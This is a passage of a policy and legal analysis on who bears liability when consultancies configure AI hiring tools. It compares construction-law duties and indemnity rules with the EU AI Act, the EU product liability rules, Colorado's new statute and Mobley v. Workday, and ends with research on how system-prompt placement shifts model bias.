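| Client | Allow enough time and resources; give the others the information they need | The employer budgets for testing and tells the consultant what the database leaves out |
| Designer | Remove foreseeable risks where reasonably practicable; otherwise reduce them and tell others about them | The consultant tests the line about unbroken employment; the head of recruitment considers the effect of the cut-off |
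| Principal designer | Coordinate safety during the design; make sure that other designers meet their duties | One named person checks how the prompt, the database and the cut-off work together |
| Contractor | Plan, manage and monitor the work under its control | Whoever installs the tool checks that it matches the approved design |

A designer is anyone who prepares or modifies a design in the course of business, which can include the client or a contractor. A steel fabricator that proposed a new arrangement of rods would be a designer. In the example, the consultant would be a designer because of the prompt, and so would the employer because it set the cut-off. The definition also covers a firm or manager who instructs someone under their control to do the design work. If a junior analyst typed the line on a manager's orders, the consultancy would also have to answer for it.

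Under construction law, someone who designs a product counts as a designer only if the product is for a particular structure. By analogy, an integrator who adapted a general-purpose model for one employer would be a designer of the CV-ranking tool, but the model's developer would not. This puts the duty on the person who knows what the tool is for.

Several other provisions would help close gaps in responsibility between the companies. A designer may not start work until it is satisfied that the client knows its own duties, so the consultant would have to raise the subject with the employer first. Designers and contractors may not accept work they lack the skills to do safely, and whoever appoints them must take reasonable steps to check that they have those skills. Where a project has more than one contractor, the client must appoint a principal designer in writing. If it fails to do so,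 it takes on the role's duties itself. That rule makes it harder for a role to stay empty because each company expected another to fill it.

When people commission work on their own homes, the regulations normally transfer their duties as client to the contractor, since a householder can't be expected to manage a building project. A similar rule could help a small employer or community bank that has no one able to supervise an AI project. But these businesses make money from the tools they commission, so it would be more reasonable to transfer only the technical duties.

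Rules like these would govern conduct during a project but would not by themselves compensate anyone. HSE, the safety regulator, enforces the British duties through the criminal law, and an injured person generally has to rely on other law to claim damages. The regulations protect health and safety, so an equivalent for hiring tools would have to name unfair exclusion among the risks designers must consider.

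### A record of every change

After the Grenfell fire, the British government asked Judith Hackitt, an engineer, to review building safety. She recommended a "golden thread", a digital record of a building's design and safety information, kept up to date throughout the building's life. The Building Safety Act 2022 and regulations made under it now require one for higher-risk buildings in England, mostly tall blocks of flats.

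Davies explains in *All change* that during construction the client must arrange an electronic record that is accurate, secure and intelligible to its users. It must show each change to the information and who made it. Before anyone departs from the approved plans, the project team must revise the relevant documents and explain how the building will still comply with the regulations. The client must notify the regulator of some changes. Major changes need the regulator's approval, which can take six weeks.

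The rules also require a principal designer or principal contractor that is replaced partway through a project to confirm in writing that its work complies. After residents move in, the people accountable for the building must keep its records accurate and up to date, as Davies describes in *Defining the golden thread*.

Such a process would probably have exposed the problem at the Hyatt Regency, where nobody calculated how the new rods would affect the connections. It might also have exposed the problem with the CV-ranking tool. Before adding the line about unbroken employment, the consultant would have had to explain in a few sentences how the ranking would still comply with discrimination law, which is hard to do without thinking about parental leave. The record would also show why the line was added, even after the consultant had moved to another client.

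Construction-style approvals would be far too slow for most changes to a prompt. A team may rewrite one several times in an afternoon, and a six-week wait would encourage people to make changes without recording them. Davies thinks the building rules will probably end design-build contracts for higher-risk buildings, because they require so much of the design to be finished before construction starts.

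The distinction between ordinary and major changes is more useful. A team might only need to log a change to the layout of the candidate summaries, but it would need to retest the tool and get the employer's approval before changing who reaches the shortlist. However, small changes in wording can have large effects on a model's output, so the team would need to run a standard set of test CVs after every change to find out which kind it had made.

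### Limits on passing responsibility to others

A duty has less effect if its holder can use a contract to pass the cost of a breach to someone else. Main contractors often have enough bargaining power to demand broad indemnities from their subcontractors. Such an indemnity might require a small electrical firm to pay for an injury caused by the main contractor's carelessness.

Most American states have anti-indemnity statutes that restrict these clauses in construction contracts. The weaker statutes void an indemnity only where the party it protects was solely at fault. Stronger ones void it to the extent that it covers any of that party's own negligence. Lawmakers worried that a firm that can pass on the cost of its carelessness has less reason to be careful, and that the subcontractor may be unable to pay.

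In the CV-ranking example, the consultancy might require the employer to indemnify it against every claim by an applicant, including claims about the consultancy's own prompt. A strong anti-indemnity rule would void the indemnity for claims about the prompt, and Colorado has already banned certain indemnities for AI decisions. The rule would also stop the employer from making a freelance prompt engineer pay for the employer's choice of a cut-off. But anti-indemnity statutes generally don't restrict liability caps, so the consultancy could still limit its liability to the employer for its own mistakes.

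A party can also try to reduce what it owes by showing that others share the blame. The High Court of Australia's *Pafburn Pty Ltd & Anor v The Owners* (2024) limited this defence. The owners' corporation of an apartment building in New South Wales had sued the builder, Pafburn, and the developer, Madarina, over alleged defects. Madarina had hired Pafburn to design and construct the building, according to the High Court of Australia's case summary. (A developer here is a company that commissions buildings, not one that trains AI models.)

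The owners relied on a 2020 statute that requires anyone carrying out construction work to take reasonable care to avoid economic loss from defects. Pafburn and Madarina replied that other firms were partly at fault. They wanted the court to limit their liability to their own shares of the fault, as the state's general law on negligence often allows.

The High Court rejected this by four votes to three, as the law firm Kerin Benson Lawyers notes in its summary. Under the statute, a company cannot meet its duty merely by choosing subcontractors carefully. If it entrusts part of the work to someone else, it is liable for that person's negligence as if the negligence were its own. The builder and the developer therefore could not reduce their liability by blaming the firms they had used. The decision concerned which defences they could raise, and the owners still had to prove that the work was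 defective. The ruling did not stop the two companies from pursuing their subcontractors separately.

The employer in the CV-ranking example is in much the same position as Madarina, because it hired another company to design and build something. Under an equivalent rule, the employer could not reduce its liability to the applicants by blaming the consultancy. If the consultancy owed the applicants a duty, it could not reduce its own liability by blaming a freelancer who had drafted the prompt.

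The economic loss rule would probably defeat the applicants' negligence claim against the consultancy. Owners of defective flats face a similar obstacle when nobody has been hurt, and many have no contract with the builder. The New South Wales parliament dealt with this by creating the duty in legislation. A parliament could do the same for job applicants, without waiting for courts to decide that integrators are professionals.

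### When one of the parties cannot pay

The rejected applicants' compensation may depend on how the law allocates liability among several wrongdoers. Under proportionate liability, each wrongdoer pays only for its own share of fault. Under joint and several liability, the applicants can recover the whole loss from any one wrongdoer, which must then try to recover the others' shares from them.

Suppose the loss is €600,000 and all three companies owe the applicants a duty. A court assigns 50% of the fault to the consultancy for the prompt and 40% to the employer for the database and the lack of proper review. The model developer bears the other 10% because it knew that its model penalised career gaps and did not warn customers. The table excludes legal costs and liability caps. Suppose also that an insolvent company pays nothing. Under joint and several liability, the solvent companies divide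 its share in proportion to their own fault.

| Situation | Consultancy pays | Employer pays | Model developer pays | Applicants receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay, under either rule | €300,000 | €240,000 | €60,000 | €600,000 |
| Consultancy insolvent, proportionate liability | €0 | €240,000 | €60,000 | €300,000 |
| Consultancy insolvent, joint and several liability | €0 | €480,000 | €120,000 | €600,000 |
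| Consultancy insolvent, employer answers for the firm it hired | €0 | €540,000 | €60,000 | €600,000 |
| Employer insolvent, proportionate liability | €300,000 | €0 | €60,000 | €360,000 |
| Employer insolvent, joint and several liability | €500,000 | €0 | €100,000 | €600,000 |

The applicants receive the same amount under either rule as long as everyone can pay. If the consultancy becomes insolvent, they lose half of their compensation under proportionate liability. A small firm with large liabilities could realistically become insolvent. Studio E, the Grenfell architect, went into liquidation in 2020, according to Building Design, four years before the inquiry's final report.

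Joint and several liability protects the applicants, but it can be harsh on a party with a minor role. If both the consultancy and the employer were insolvent, the developer would have to pay the full €600,000, ten times its share. Applicants might also sue the developer simply because it was the richest of the three. Some American states therefore impose joint and several liability only on parties above a certain share of the fault.

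The case for making one company cover another's share is strongest when the first chose to work with the second. The employer selected the consultancy and could have asked about its insurance and finances, which the applicants could not do. The developer may never have heard of the consultancy, particularly if the developer sells access to its model through standard terms. A rule like the one in Pafburn follows this distinction, since the employer covers the firm it hired and the developer pays only its own €60,000. But the rule would not help the applicants if the employer were insolvent, because the consultancy did not entrust any of its work to the employer. The applicants would then receive €360,000, as under proportionate liability.

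### How far the comparison holds

An engineer can calculate from a drawing whether a beam will hold before anyone makes it. Reading a system prompt does not reveal exactly how the model will respond. The nearest equivalent to the engineer's calculation is testing the prompt on a range of CVs, which may miss some problems.

The difference is smaller than it looks, because inspection works only when someone does it properly. The Hyatt drawings carried review stamps from the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect. The council's inspectors failed at Grenfell. An employer that signed off on a prompt without looking at any test results would add little protection.

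A larger difference is that Missouri could punish Duncan and Gillum by revoking their licences, while an integrator usually has no licence to lose. That weakens the comparison for professional discipline but not for duties based on roles. Britain's regulations treat anyone who does design work as a designer, with or without a professional title. A regulator could likewise fine a consultancy or stop it from supplying a tool without first creating a licensed profession.

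Insurance affects whether any of these duties leads to compensation. Architects and engineers commonly carry it, and their clients often insist on it. Insurers have less experience with AI. In *The Engineer's Dilemma*, Naser (2025) warns that unclear liability rules may lead insurers to raise premiums for engineers who use machine learning in their own designs, or to exclude such work. Integrators could face the same problem. If lawmakers gave them heavier duties without ensuring they could buy insurance, more judgments might go unpaid.

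Construction failures are also easier to notice. Federal investigators arrived in Kansas City within days of the collapse of two walkways. A hiring tool that wrongly ranks a candidate 140th leaves no visible damage, and the candidate may think that others were better qualified. Rules that depend on victims coming forward would therefore work less well for hiring tools than for buildings. The law would have to rely more on duties that apply before any harm occurs, such as testing and keeping records.

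The greatest difficulty is that a building mostly stays as its builders left it. A steel supplier cannot alter the rods in a walkway after the hotel has opened, but a model developer can update a model while hundreds of organisations are using it. Naser notes a related mismatch between engineering codes, which are mostly static documents, and machine learning models, which may drift from the state in which someone validated them. The dam in Spearin's case already existed when the government drew up its plans, whereas a comparable problem in an AI system can arise after everyone has signed off the work.

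A duty based on roles can cover some changes made after handover. If the employer's staff rewrote the prompt, they would become its designers and take on the duty to test it. An update by the model developer could alter the ranking just as much as a new prompt, but a British-style definition would not cover it, because the developer did not make the change for this particular tool.

It would be unfair to hold the consultancy responsible for an update that came after its contract ended. Paul Hyett, an architect who gave expert evidence to the Grenfell inquiry, advises colleagues not to accept liability for work they have no authority to control, and quotes the saying "No responsibility without authority". The employer still has authority over the tool, since it can stop using it, but may not have anyone who can test it. If the British rule on unfilled roles applied here, the employer would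 have to appoint someone to retest the tool whenever the model changed, perhaps by keeping the consultancy on a small retainer. If it appointed nobody, it would hold that duty itself.

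## Whether current law reaches the people who configure AI systems

People who propose giving integrators the duty of a professional or a builder assume that integrators have few duties now. A supporter of the contractual approach could reply that the law already applies to them, if only through their clients. The most relevant statutes are very new. The European Union amended its AI Act in 2026, its revised product liability rules apply to products marketed after 9 December 2026, and a Colorado law on automated decisions takes effect in January 2027. None has a separate category for integrators, so a consultant's legal position depends on definitions that lawmakers wrote mainly for other companies.

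### The provider under the AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the provider of a high-risk system. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so a tool that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk. Its provider must manage risks, check the data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and ensure the system is accurate and robust. The provider must also carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements, before anyone uses the system. The deployer has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and choosing competent people to oversee the tool.

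A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then supplies it or puts it into service under their own name. Putting a system into service includes starting to use it oneself, so an employer that commissions a CV-ranking tool for its own recruiters can be the provider without having built any of it. On this reading, the employer is both provider and deployer, and the consultancy is neither. The employer would have to assess the line about unbroken employment, and the consultancy that wrote it would have no duty as a provider to test it.

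If the consultancy instead sells the same tool to several employers under its own brand, it becomes the provider and each employer is only a deployer, even though the consultant may have done identical work in both cases. The Act gives regulators a company they can easily identify, as the contractual approach recommends, but that company may not have made the important choices.

### Three ways to take over the provider's duties

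A company can also become a provider after someone else has put a system on the market. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's online copy of the amended text, this can happen to any distributor, importer, deployer or "other third-party". A consultancy could be such a third party. There are three triggers:

- The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
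- The company makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk. This means a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.
- The company changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. This includes general-purpose systems.

The change of purpose matters most to integrators because they often start with a general-purpose model. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) applies the triggers to hypothetical cases, one of which closely resembles the CV-ranking tool. In that case, a company licenses a general-purpose AI system and sends it a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt. The system returns a ranked shortlist with reasons for each candidate. Schnurr concludes that the company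 has become the provider of a high-risk system because it gave the system a high-risk purpose, even though it made no technical changes.

The think tank CERRE published the paper in a series that received "support and/or input" from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Companies like these have an interest in how broadly the Commission interprets the triggers. CERRE's members also include regulators and universities, and the paper attributes its views to Schnurr alone.

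In Schnurr's case, one company both builds and uses the tool. When an employer hires a consultancy, it is less clear which of them changed the purpose. The employer decided to use AI for hiring, but the consultancy wrote the prompt that turned a general-purpose system into a recruitment tool. A regulator would probably start with the employer, which had the tool developed and uses it as its own. The consultancy's position would be weaker if the employer had asked for a general office assistant and the consultancy had suggested using it to rank candidates.

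### Changes to settings

Integrators also adjust products that a vendor has already assessed as high-risk. Schnurr imagines a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's human resources department reconfigures the tool to evaluate existing employees for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Unless the vendor's assessment anticipated these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

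A smaller change is harder to classify. Suppose the HR department uses the vendor's settings page to adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. The code and training data stay the same, but the tool may now favour different people. Schnurr leaves open whether this change is substantial. The line about unbroken employment raises the same question, because it is a scoring weight expressed in words. If a consultant added such a line to a vendor's product, it might change who gets an interview without making anyone a new provider, and the vendor would remain the provider even though it had not chosen all the ranking criteria.

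Schnurr observes that vendors can choose how broadly to define their original assessment. The broader it is, the more later changes it could cover and the less reassessment it leaves to customers. A careful consultant would therefore ask what the assessment covers before changing any settings.

Schnurr wants the Commission to publish criteria for substantial modification, with examples. The suggested examples include "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities", new safety thresholds and changes to human oversight. The line about unbroken employment adds no capability, but it could still qualify under another of Schnurr's criteria, a significant effect on bias. Schnurr also warns that too broad a definition could discourage companies from improving their systems. One suggested compromise is to check periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. That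 would suit system prompts, which teams often revise a few words at a time.

A high-risk use can also develop without an integrator. In another of Schnurr's cases, a company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. HR staff still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare applicants' skills and experience. It is unclear whether this makes the company a provider. If it does, many ordinary employers could become providers because of what their staff ask an assistant to do.

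Integrators may not be able to avoid the rules by dividing a tool into parts. According to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat AI systems that work together as one when classifying them, and assess split designs as a whole. A consultancy could not easily argue that one program only read the CVs while another only sorted them. The law firm adds that the draft does not explain where a single system begins and ends. It is therefore unclear whether the employer's applicant database would be part of the CV-ranking tool.

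### What suppliers must share

When a new provider takes over under one of the three triggers, the original provider loses that role for that system but must help its successor. The 2026 amendments to Article 25(2) make this duty more specific by requiring the original provider to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. A supplier that knew its general-purpose system penalised career gaps would have to tell the new provider.

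The supplier can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a restriction is easy to write, and an integrator that ignored it would leave the new provider with all the legal duties and no right to the supplier's help. Schnurr notes that it is unclear where the restriction must appear and whether the supplier must also enforce it with technical safeguards.

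Article 25(4) may apply to a consultancy that is not a provider. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI model, tools, services, components or processes for that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. A consultancy that configures the CV-ranking tool appears to supply such a service. Its contract with the employer should then cover access to the system prompt, and ideally the reasons for each instruction.

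This is the AI Act's most direct obligation on a consultant who works under a client's name, but it operates through a contract, and the rejected applicants are not parties to that contract. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which would help small employers. This provision has no equivalent to the opt-out in Article 25(2). Schnurr points out that a supplier that prohibits high-risk uses might therefore still owe help as a component supplier.

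Schnurr finds no apparent duty for a company that modifies an AI system to share information with the original provider. If a consultant modifying a vendor's product discovers that it gives lower scores to people returning from leave, the vendor and its other customers may never find out.

The Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a high-risk system significantly affects them. A rejected applicant could use this right to get an explanation from the employer, but not from the consultant. The Act does not entitle the applicant to compensation, which they would normally seek under national discrimination law.

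### Rules that have not started yet

The amendments postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, including those for recruitment tools, from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation follow in 2028. Slaughter and May report that the Act's enforcement framework has been active since 2 August 2026, but regulators cannot yet use it to enforce the postponed duties. The Act also mostly exempts high-risk systems already in use when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A tool that a consultancy installs in early 2027 might therefore stay outside the rules for years.

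The AI Office plans guidelines on dividing responsibilities along the AI value chain, the EU's term for the companies that develop, adapt and use a system. It was still preparing them when CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) appeared on 22 June. In September, Slaughter and May were still working from a draft of the guidelines on high-risk classification, and found that many of the issues most important to providers remained unclear. Employers and consultancies that sign long contracts now have to guess which of them will be the provider in 2028, or agree on it themselves and hope a regulator accepts their reading.

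### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, governs compensation for damage caused by defective products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Claimants don't have to prove carelessness, but they must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage of a kind the directive covers, and that the defect caused it.

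The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Its definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product, has one designed or made, or develops one for its own use. The consultancy and the employer could therefore both be manufacturers of the CV-ranking tool. The directive's definition covers a company that develops a product for a client to use under the client's name, while the AI Act's definition of a provider does not.

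The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component makes the finished product defective. An AI model can be such a component, but its developer has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. A developer whose model followed the line about unbroken employment would have a good case for this defence.

Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Product safety law determines which modifications are substantial. Where that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in the original risk assessment, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The uncertainty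 about scoring weights could therefore affect compensation claims too.

It is also unclear how the directive applies to a consultant who supplies only the text of a system prompt. Its introductory recitals distinguish software from information, which is not a product. The consultant might argue that the prompt is information, but a consultancy that delivers a working tool could hardly argue the same.

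The directive would help a patient injured by a badly configured hospital system. A court could order the consultancy to disclose relevant evidence, and could presume that the system was defective if the consultancy refused. If several companies were liable, the patient could recover the full amount from any of them. A liability cap in the hospital's contract would not reduce what the consultancy owed the patient.

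The rejected job applicants would gain much less. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. It excludes pure economic loss, and its recitals specify that discrimination or a breach of privacy is not by itself grounds for a claim. The applicants therefore could not claim just for losing the chance of an interview. The employer could not use the directive to recover its own losses either, because only natural persons can claim. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make some fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

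Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement the directive in national law, and a claimant would normally rely on that law. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an injured person cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Products already on the market or in use by that date remain under the older rules, whose application to software was disputed.

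### Who counts as a developer in Colorado

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it before it took effect. The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops that duty and focuses on documentation and notices. It applies to automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, including hiring, and it lists ranking candidates as one kind of influence.

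A developer is a person doing business in Colorado that develops or sells such a tool, makes a component intended for one, or deliberately modifies another technology so that it becomes one. The modification must materially affect the technology's "intended, documented, advertised, configured, or contracted use". A consultancy that turns a general-purpose model into a CV-ranking tool for a Colorado employer would very probably be a developer, even if the tool did not carry its name. The AI Act is much less clear about how it would treat the same consultancy.

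The definition excludes an earlier developer if an unaffiliated company changes the system's intended use. It also excludes the maker of a component if someone builds the component into a covered tool without the maker's actual knowledge. These exclusions would often protect the developer of a general-purpose model.

The statute also doesn't count a company as a developer if it develops and uses a tool for its own internal purposes. An employer whose staff build the CV-ranking tool is therefore a deployer but not a developer. This is partly reasonable, because the employer has no customer to inform. But it also means a prompt engineer on the staff has no statutory duty to give the recruiters the documentation that an outside consultancy would owe their employer.

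From January 2027, a developer must describe the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses and known limitations, and give instructions for monitoring and human review. It must tell deployers about material updates and keep relevant records, including version identifiers and change logs, for at least three years. These records could help an investigator establish when the line about unbroken employment was added. However, the duty to disclose limitations covers only known ones, so a consultancy that never tested the line would have less to disclose than one that tested it carefully.

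The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would add a category called "midstream developer" for a company that builds someone else's covered technology into its own covered product and supplies that product to others. If the recipient is a developer, or a deployer that configures the product further, the midstream developer would have to obtain the earlier developers' documents, as far as is reasonable, and pass them on. The department's example is a company that builds an application on other companies' language models. A consultant who works inside a client's account and has no product of their own might not fit this category, even if they are a developer under the statute.

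### What a rejected applicant can find out

Colorado's rules would give a rejected applicant some of the information missing from the CV-ranking example. Within 30 days of the decision, the employer must explain in plain language what part the tool played. It must also tell the applicant how to request more information, including the name of the tool's developer if the employer has received it. The applicant might then discover that an outside consultancy was involved.

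The August draft would also require the employer to give the principal reasons for the decision. Citing internal policies would be too vague, but in one of the draft's examples, "credit score and length of employment" is specific enough. An applicant who had taken a year of parental leave might recognise the problem from a similar explanation without seeing the system prompt.

The applicant could also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as commercially reasonable. The reviewer would need training, authority to change the decision and enough information to understand the main factors behind it, and could not simply defer to the tool. The recruiters in the example would not meet this standard if they read only summaries of the twenty highest-ranked candidates.

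Only the state attorney general, not applicants, can enforce these rights in court. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. Companies that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly have no right to this period.

### How Colorado divides the liability

The statute has separate provisions for discrimination claims under state law. A developer or a deployer may be liable, and the court must divide fault between them according to what each did wrong.

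Suppose applicants prove unlawful discrimination and a court assesses their loss at $600,000. It assigns 60% of the fault to the consultancy and 40% to the employer, so the consultancy's share is $360,000 and the employer's is $240,000. A $200,000 liability cap in the contract between the consultancy and the employer does not reduce what the consultancy owes the applicants.

This could make the consultancy more careful. Under the cap in the earlier example, a €20,000 test saved the consultancy only €16,000 on average. If it had to pay 60% of the loss, the same test would save it €28,800 and would be worth running.

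The applicants may still not recover their full damages if the consultancy cannot pay its share. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) and Davis Polk (2026), both law-firm summaries, report that the statute rules out joint and several liability. The statute's text is less absolute. It does not create such liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law", so applicants have some room to argue that another rule allows it.

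A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to. This limit would probably protect a consultancy that built a tool for summarising meetings if the employer used it to rank candidates, but it would not protect the consultant in the CV-ranking example, who built the tool to rank candidates. Goodwin expects developers to define intended uses more precisely in their contracts. A consultancy might specify that recruiters must read every CV, and then blame the employer for reviewing only the top twenty. That defence would be weak if the consultancy had set up the tool to show recruiters only twenty.

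The statute voids contract terms that make one party cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts, much as many states do with indemnities in construction. The consultancy could not make the employer pay for claims arising from its own prompt. The ban does not protect a deployer that used a tool in an unintended way if the developer supplied the required documentation. Both parties can still buy insurance, and the statute otherwise leaves their commercial terms in force. Goodwin thinks the ban may encourage both sides to test their systems, because neither can transfer the whole risk to the other.

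These provisions apply only to discrimination, so they would not help a customer who lost money because of a badly configured chatbot. Even for discrimination, the statute creates no new private right to sue. The applicants would have to sue under existing law, and a consultancy that was never their employer might argue that this law does not cover it.

### Doubts about enforcement in January

The AI company xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 law in federal court, and the US Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. Colorado's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the court's order also covers the replacement law and bars enforcement for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. On 8 October, Mills reported in *Colorado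 AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) that the case was continuing and enforcement remained suspended.

The statute can still take effect while the attorney general cannot enforce it. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column published on 20 November, treats 1 January 2027 as the date by which companies must comply. The order restrains the attorney general but not private claimants, so courts could presumably apply the rules on dividing fault to discrimination claims over decisions made from that date.

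Colorado's detailed rules were also unfinished in the autumn. The attorney general must adopt them before 1 January, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The office issued a revised draft on 6 October and scheduled a public hearing for 26 October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Consumer and privacy groups, including EPIC, wanted stronger rules.

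One of the Chamber's objections is to the October draft's presumption that a deployer knows the source of any personal data a vendor uses on its behalf, including sources further up the chain. Crenshaw argues that this is unworkable for companies with many suppliers. If the presumption survives, employers will have a strong reason to demand the information before they sign a contract, which would let them trace the data further up the chain.

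### Vendors as agents of employers

US federal law may reach some vendors without a new AI statute. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applicants. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, alleged that more than 100 of his applications through Workday's platform had failed, and that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

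In Mobley v. Workday, Workday argued that it was not Mobley's prospective employer. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Federal anti-discrimination laws can apply to an agent when an employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. The court distinguished software that takes part in the decision from software that merely applies an employer's criteria. It rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency.

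In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's tools had discriminated against anyone.

The agent theory fits a consultancy best if it continues to run the tool for its client, because it could then be screening applicants on the employer's behalf, as Workday allegedly did. If the consultancy configured the tool and left, it could reply that the employer had hired it to design a screening process, not to screen anyone. Because the consultant chose the rule about unbroken employment, the two sides would also disagree about whether the tool merely applied the managers' criteria, and a court could side with either.

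Under the same federal statutes, an employer is generally liable for the work of its own staff, and courts usually do not hold employees personally liable. The agent theory would therefore add little if an in-house prompt engineer had written the line.

### The CV-ranking tool under each law

The table assumes that the tool is built on a general-purpose model, that the employer uses it under its own name, and that the consultancy leaves after handing it over. It also assumes that each law's main duties have taken effect.

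| Law | An outside consultancy configures the tool | The employer's own staff configure it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The employer is probably both provider and deployer. The consultancy probably needs a written agreement to share information and give help. It could be the provider if a regulator decides that it changed the model's purpose. | The employer is both provider and deployer. The staff have no separate legal role. |
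| EU Product Liability Directive | The consultancy and the employer may both be manufacturers. The applicants cannot claim for a lost opportunity or for discrimination alone. | The employer may be the manufacturer. The applicants face the same limit on their losses. |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The consultancy is probably a developer and the employer is a deployer. A court divides fault between them if state discrimination law covers both. | The employer is a deployer but not a developer. It answers for its own staff's choices. |
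| US federal discrimination law | The employer can be liable. The consultancy might be liable as its agent, but the argument is weaker after the consultancy has left. | The employer can be liable. The staff are usually not personally liable. |

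## What experiments show about the effect of configuration and about blame

Colorado's statute requires a court to divide fault for discrimination between developers and deployers according to what each did wrong. For the CV-ranking tool, the court would need to know how many applicants lost an interview because of the line about unbroken employment, and how many the model would have marked down anyway. Where a jury decides, the result also depends on whom ordinary people blame when an AI system does harm. Researchers have run experiments on both questions, though few had integrators in mind.

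### The same fact in the system prompt and in the user's message

In *Position is Power* (2025), Neumann, Zafar and colleagues tested whether models treat a fact about the user differently depending on whether it appears in the system prompt or the user's message. In one version, the system prompt described the user, for example as a Christian. In the other, the user wrote "I am a Christian" and the system prompt only told the model to be a helpful assistant. The researchers compared the two versions for 50 groups, in categories that EU data-protection law specially protects, such as ethnicity, religion, health and trade union membership. They tested a larger and a smaller model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

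For the first task, each model wrote a 200-word description of each group for each kind of user, and a classifier scored how negative each description was, from 0 to 1. The researchers measured how much each group's score varied with the audience and averaged this over all 50 groups. For five of the six models, scores varied more when the system prompt identified the user than when users identified themselves. The difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o, but practically zero for GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists neutrally to users who called themselves socialists, but described them as people who help to perpetuate economic inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist.

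In the second task, the models ranked four cases by priority, such as patients awaiting an organ transplant, in each of 40 scenarios. Stating the user's identity in the system prompt usually moved the ranking further from the one the model gave when no identity was stated. The larger models showed the opposite pattern when given hints about the user's habits and values instead of a stated identity.

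The two versions also differed in wording. Only the system prompt instructed the model to answer in a way that was true to the user's identity, and some of the effect may come from that instruction. This matters less to an integrator, who chooses both the wording and the placement, but it weakens the claim that position alone caused the effect. The identity was also that of the person asking, not of the people being ranked, as if the CV-ranking tool had been given the recruiter's religion.

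Neumann and colleagues also worry about systems whose prompts come from several firms. A model developer, a software vendor and a consultancy may each add instructions without seeing the others'. If the finished system is biased, none of them can tell whether the cause is its own prompt, an earlier one or the combination. The researchers ask, without answering, whether each firm should be responsible only for its own text or also for how it interacts with the rest. Their experiment added a single prompt to whatever the developer had built in, so it did not test such combinations.

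The most useful result for dividing fault is how much the models differed. A consultant who had seen the change do nothing in GPT-4o mini could not assume it would do nothing in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is a reason to expect integrators to test the prompt on the model they will use, and developers to disclose strong reactions they know about.

### Harmless details in a hiring prompt

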